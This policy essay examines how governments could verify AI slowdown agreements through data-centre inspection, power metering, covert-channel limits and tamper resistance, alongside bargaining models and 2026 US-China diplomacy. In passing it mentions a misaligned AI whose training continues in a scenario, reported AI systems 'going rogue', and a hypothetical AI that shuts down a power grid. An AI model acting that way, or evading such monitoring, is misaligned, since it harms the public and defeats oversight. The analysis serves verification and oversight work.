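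A closed data centre is far easier to check than a working one. Inspectors can disconnect the power, seal the equipment and return at random to examine the seals, all without seeing any code or weights. Power meters can monitor the site continuously between visits. Epoch AI's figures imply that a data centre draws about 1.3 kilowatts per H100e, including cooling, so a site with 100,000 H100e draws about 130 megawatts when busy. If the site is supposed to be shut, drawing even 1 per cent of that would need an explanation.

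The MIRI draft relies on power use and satellite images mainly to find large undeclared sites, because small ones use too little power to stand out. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 13 megawatts and need a lot of cooling, while one of 100 would draw about 130 kilowatts, no more than many ordinary businesses.

Closing everything would take away nearly $1 billion worth of computing a day, assuming that the 20 million H100e manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 rent for $2 an hour each. Hospitals, banks and software companies that rely on AI would lose access to it. Governments could seal only the largest training sites, but the rest would then need the workload checks that aren't ready.

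Keeping sites open under human inspection is more intrusive. Inspectors would have to look at logs and question engineers, and might learn how a company trains its models. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that any added assurance may expose valuable information, and that any effort to protect this information leaves more doubt. The low-trust design is meant to avoid this tradeoff by having machines check the sensitive information and show people only the result.

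### Problems still to solve

Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep hidden communication between ordinary servers below a few thousand bits a second, and that this could make undeclared work impractical. Leaks from the isolated cluster matter much more. Even a few bits could be serious, because the cluster holds weights and customers' data alongside a computer that the rival controls. The cluster might fill only three racks, which makes it easier to guard, but every monitored data centre may need one. Sharing clusters would leave fewer places to protect, but operators would have to send sensitive data between sites.

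Someone could tamper with the equipment at any point in its life, including during manufacture and installation. Cankaya doesn't believe that seals or special chips can stop a capable government from doing this. He wants cameras, sensors or guards from varied backgrounds to watch the equipment continuously, along with random inspections of its parts. An attacker could practise on a private copy of the system, so the designers need their own attackers to find its weaknesses first.

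Non-standard chips make more work for inspectors. Most published tests use Nvidia hardware, but Google and Amazon design their own chips, and China has a mixture of Nvidia, Huawei and other makes. Each type differs in how it rounds numbers and uses power, so inspectors would need replay software and reference recordings for all of them. A country with older or unusual chips might be unable to provide evidence as good as its rival's, even if it were acting in good faith.

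More people are now working on these problems. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting in May on how outsiders can get reliable evidence about AI systems. In July, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

Cankaya wants the checks to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware they monitor, and ideally less than 1 per cent. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, a site with 100,000 of them holds chips worth $3.1 billion, so the checks could cost up to $310 million, or $31 million on the stricter target. He also wants governments to be able to install them within weeks or months of a decision. These cost and time limits are design requirements, not estimates of what engineers can deliver. Meeting them would require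 preparing factories, spare parts and trained inspectors before anyone had signed an agreement.

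## Getting governments to sign and to stay

In his 2025 interview with Douthat, Vice President Vance said he didn't know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) treats this as an example of the assurance dilemma. In this dilemma, two rivals could both gain from an agreement but may fail to make one because neither can be sure that the other will keep it.

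Better inspections reduce that doubt. But a government may also refuse because it hopes to win, and inspections do less to prevent that. In the North and South example, caution on both sides is worth 4 to each, and a race is worth 2. Suppose rushing alone is worth 10, so both are tempted to sign an agreement and then cheat. If inspectors expose the cheating early enough for the other side to resume racing, the cheat gets 2 instead of 10. If the chance of early exposure is *d*, cheating is worth 10 − 8*d* on average, which is less than 4 only if *d* is above 75 per cent. If rushing alone is worth 50, *d* has to be above about 96 per cent.

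Inspections won't persuade North to sign if it expects to win an open race. If it values that race at 5 instead of 2, it would rather race than sign even an agreement that South is certain to keep. Vance mentioned only his doubt about China, so his answer doesn't show whether he would pause if he were sure that China would.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. War on the Rocks recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that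 would have required inspections.

Experts could estimate the chance of catching a secret nuclear test with three inspections a year or with seven, but governments had to decide what chance was enough. Suppose that 100 suspicious tremors occur in a year and one of them is a test. Inspectors who choose sites at random have a 3 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 7 per cent chance with seven. If other intelligence narrows the list to ten sites, the chances rise to 30 and 70 per cent.

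Each visit would also have given the visitors an opportunity to spy, and inspections of data centres would do the same. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From this they could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

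How serious this is depends on the technology. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from a distance. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, partly for this reason and partly because governments disagreed about commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. War on the Rocks places AI between these cases. A large cluster is as visible as a silo, but like a fermenter it can do both permitted and forbidden work.

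### When one solution worsens another problem

Improvements in monitoring can also make an agreement harder to reach. War on the Rocks argues that the problems feed one another, roughly as follows:

1. Better software lets inspectors detect a forbidden training run from less data.
2. The same software extracts more secrets from that data. Routine reports, combined with power use, hiring and satellite images, might reveal how fast a laboratory is running its experiments.
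3. The inspected country therefore wants to release less, especially as its rival can store the data and analyse it again with future software.
4. Releasing less leaves more doubt, and opponents of the agreement at home use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

The suggested remedy is to separate evidence of compliance from all other information and let the inspected country confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya's low-trust design tries to do this by sending out little more than a list of hashes. Even that list could reveal how busy a site was unless the operator added dummy traffic. According to War on the Rocks, no such separation has been proven to work against a determined state.

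Governments could instead agree to warn each other without limiting what either may build. Each would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint body monitor it. Such an agreement would be easier to accept because neither side would have to slow down, and both would avoid emergency responses to surprises. It makes most sense if neither expects a small lead to become permanent, because a leader that could make its lead permanent would be giving away its advantage.

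*AI 2027* assumes that a lead could be decisive, so a warning agreement would be hard to reach in its scenario. The agreement also wouldn't stop a misaligned AI, because OpenBrain could declare the training of Agent-4 and continue it. But the declarations and monitoring equipment could later become the basis for limits.

### Whether both sides would gain

Inspections can protect an agreement only if both sides want it. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the AI Futures Project mistakes a shared fear for an agreement. The United States and China may both fear losing control of AI, but they would still have to settle who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects sites linked to the military. Plan A attracts China with published algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. Friedman thinks Washington is especially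 unlikely to accept those concessions, and that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

A numerical example shows when the United States and China could find terms they would both accept. Suppose each country values winning the race safely at 1, and losing it or causing a disaster at 0. A deal avoids disaster and lets them divide the 1 between them. The United States thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and China thinks it has a 40 per cent chance. These add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one side is overconfident. Neither will accept less from a deal than it expects from racing.

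| Chance that a race ends in disaster | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

If both governments put the danger at 10 per cent, together they demand more than there is to divide, so even perfect inspections wouldn't produce a deal. Terms that both would accept exist once both put the danger above about 17 per cent, and they become easier to find as that estimate rises. Plan A therefore depends heavily on both governments coming to share its view of the danger.

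Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory of politics. He argues that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI of their own to a stronger international project that exposed their research, constrained their military and weakened the Party's control. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement raises a similar objection about the American side, saying that the scenario seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of a race to superintelligence by 2028, whereas many politicians treat AI and China as separate issues.

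*Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* answers part of this objection. It argues that the present situation is terrible for China, and that China will realise this as AI improves and the United States stays ahead. A commenter replied that a country in that position has many options besides a negotiated settlement. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders also consider theft and action against Taiwan. *Our response* also concedes that events would never follow Plan A exactly, but says planning is still useful. Choosing one of the plan's less open versions of research transparency would make the plan easier for Washington to accept but give China less reason to sign.

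Friedman also doubts that either government could carry out the plan. American laboratories and data centres are private property, Congress controls spending, courts would hear the companies' objections, and the Senate must consent to formal treaties. China can direct its companies much more easily but is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. He thinks Plan A assumes each country has the other's strengths. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union would each want something in return for taking part.

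The timetable makes these problems worse. According to Friedman, the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years, although the project's own assessment lists core parts of the inspection work as not started or behind schedule. He would have governments begin with smaller steps, such as notifying each other of large projects, visiting declared civilian clusters, sharing tests for catastrophic capabilities and easing export controls in return for compliance. These are more realistic politically, but like Plan A they may come too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027.

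### How a signed deal could unravel

The AI Futures Project's supplement *Deal Decline* examines how a signed agreement might unravel. Friedman reports that the project's own analysis gives a roughly 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6 per cent a year. He also reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. Together these figures imply a 2 to 8 per cent chance that governments adopt the plan and it lasts a decade without serious impairment. It could still be worth attempting if the alternatives are worse. But because the deal has roughly even odds of failing, it needs a plan for what happens if it does, especially if its members have been building up the chips that Davidson calls dry tinder.

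Chatham House's *The US and Russia* describes several reasons nuclear treaties have failed. President George W. Bush decided in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences. The United States later suspended its part in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles after years of concern that Russia was violating it. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, because it no longer wanted American inspectors at its facilities. That treaty expired in February 2026, and negotiations on a successor had not begun.

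Better sensors would probably not have saved any of these treaties. The United States already believed it had found violations of the missile treaty, and Russia withdrew the New START inspectors' access. Inspections at data centres would also depend on the host's permission.

A deal can also break down without cheating if the balance of power changes. Suppose both sides put the danger of a race at 20 per cent and sign a deal that gives the United States a share of 0.66 and China 0.34. After several years of access to published research, China thinks it would win a race half the time, so it expects 0.40 from racing, more than the deal gives it. The United States now thinks its chance of winning is 60 per cent and would accept 0.48. A new division could satisfy both, but they have to agree on one before China leaves. Friedman therefore wants an agreement to include outside dispute resolution,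 withdrawal periods and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader.

American elections create a similar risk. Two presidential elections, in 2032 and 2036, fall between a deal in 2029 and the start of 2040. If each had a one in four chance of producing a president who left the deal, the deal would have only a 56 per cent chance of surviving both.

Plan A tries to discourage governments from leaving by letting each side destroy the other's data centres, but that power could also put them off signing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on LessWrong, imagines that China's economy depends less on AI chips than America's. China could then gain by triggering the destruction of everyone's compute, and American politicians who foresaw this would reject the arrangement. The critique adds that the danger from this arrangement would be concrete from the day a government signed,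 unlike the diffuse and uncertain danger of an AI takeover.

### Agreement after a disaster

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, don't expect a treaty either. In 2024 they published the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk that the US government had commissioned. They have since interviewed leading arms-control negotiators for a post titled *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. In an interview with Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it, which takes two thirds of the senators voting.

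The Harris brothers expect leaders to act only after an "AI Chernobyl", an accident that kills many people. Jeremie Harris gives the example of a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. He thinks Trump would then deal directly with Xi Jinping. But the United States would need to be sure that China had stopped, and Harris says the technology to confirm this doesn't exist yet. The brothers therefore want the government to prepare its means of enforcement in advance.

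A personal agreement between two leaders would be easier to sign than a treaty because it would not need the Senate's approval. It would also be harder to keep, since a later president could abandon it without the Senate.

The history of nuclear arms control gives this prediction some support. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that nuclear talks achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nine months after the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a hotline agreement and the limited test ban. The council thinks China is sceptical about arms control partly because it never went through such a crisis with another power.

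The example also shows the limits of what a crisis can achieve. Even after coming close to nuclear war, the two governments couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests. Nine months is also how long it takes to get from automated coding to superintelligence in *AI 2027*'s race ending, so an AI disaster in that story might come too late for diplomacy. A government might also mistake the disaster for an attack. If an AI shut down a power grid, the country's leaders could blame a foreign cyberattack and retaliate before anyone found the cause.

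Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* suggests that a much smaller shock, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, was a very important reason why AI safety returned to the US and Chinese governments' public agenda. The two governments had previously held only one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

### Letters, essays and talks in 2026

People inside the AI companies called for government action before the two presidents reached any agreement. In a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they requested tools to control the pace of AI. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI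 promised to match that. The other two steps also need rivals or governments to act.

Xi visited the White House later that month. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. They agreed on a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would be by November. China's State Council called it an AI dialogue and said the next exchange would be in November.

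Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims more fully on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human judgement. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but warned against illusions about their differences.

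Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that their main result was an agreement that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Trump then told reporters that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he did not say what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Xi took a similar position to the one he held in September. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which said he called for joint work to keep AI under human control.

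TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. Inspecting chips would help little, because a record of what a chip computed doesn't show whether an officer considered the AI's advice or merely approved it. Many older arms agreements also lack checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, analysed 128 arms-control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Governments will evidently sign agreements that they can't verify, but slowing down AI would require them to give up much more than the military AI agreement does.

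Meanwhile, American policy on computing power was moving away from Plan A, which would put American data centres in Mongolia. KJZZ reports that on 20 November Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that tried. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to the Straits Times, Bessent said the military agreement would not affect competition over AI and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

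China has also made broader proposals, including a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. Friedman describes China's official policy as support for international AI safety combined with a strong commitment to sovereignty and its own technological capacity. These proposals show that Beijing wants a say in international rules, but they are much weaker evidence that it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

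American opponents of a deal distrust China's interest in one. The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, argues that China favours controls on AI because it is behind and because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. Reliable inspections would address the cheating, but not the complaint that a slowdown helps whoever is behind. Plan A expects China to sign for that same reason. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks about shared concerns and crisis management but opposes any enforceable limit, and warns that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks.

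Supporters of the dialogue have modest expectations. Before the September meeting, the Center for American Progress urged both governments to discuss the risk of losing control of advanced models, but said nobody should expect a treaty. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts a process of at least one to two years that is unlikely to produce a single arms-control treaty. Several American agencies are competing to lead the testing of advanced models, which is still voluntary. In China, at least eight bodies share the responsibility, and none has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier AI. Even if both presidents wanted an agreement, their officials might have no obvious counterparts to work out the details with.

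### Evidence of influence

Rodriguez and Cox name Vance among the readers of *AI 2027*, and he is still the clearest link between a race scenario and a senior official. But any vice president might have asked Vance's question about China without reading the scenario.

The July letter's request for tools is more closely connected to verification research. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside companies overlaps with that research, but the overlap doesn't show that one led to the other.

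The US-China agreements appear to coincide with the scenarios rather than draw on them. The sentences announcing the September dialogue mention no scenario, chip count or inspection. The pattern resembles *AI 2027*, in which China seeks limits and the United States resists because it is ahead, but both governments had ordinary strategic reasons to behave that way. Recent events also offer more direct explanations. Geopolitechs points to Claude Mythos, and the Center for American Progress points to incidents of AI systems going rogue. KJZZ links the promise of guardrails to political pressure over technology outages in the United States.

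Plan A had no obvious route into law when its supporters began looking for one. *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, another LessWrong post, asks whether there is a bill readers could urge their representatives to support.
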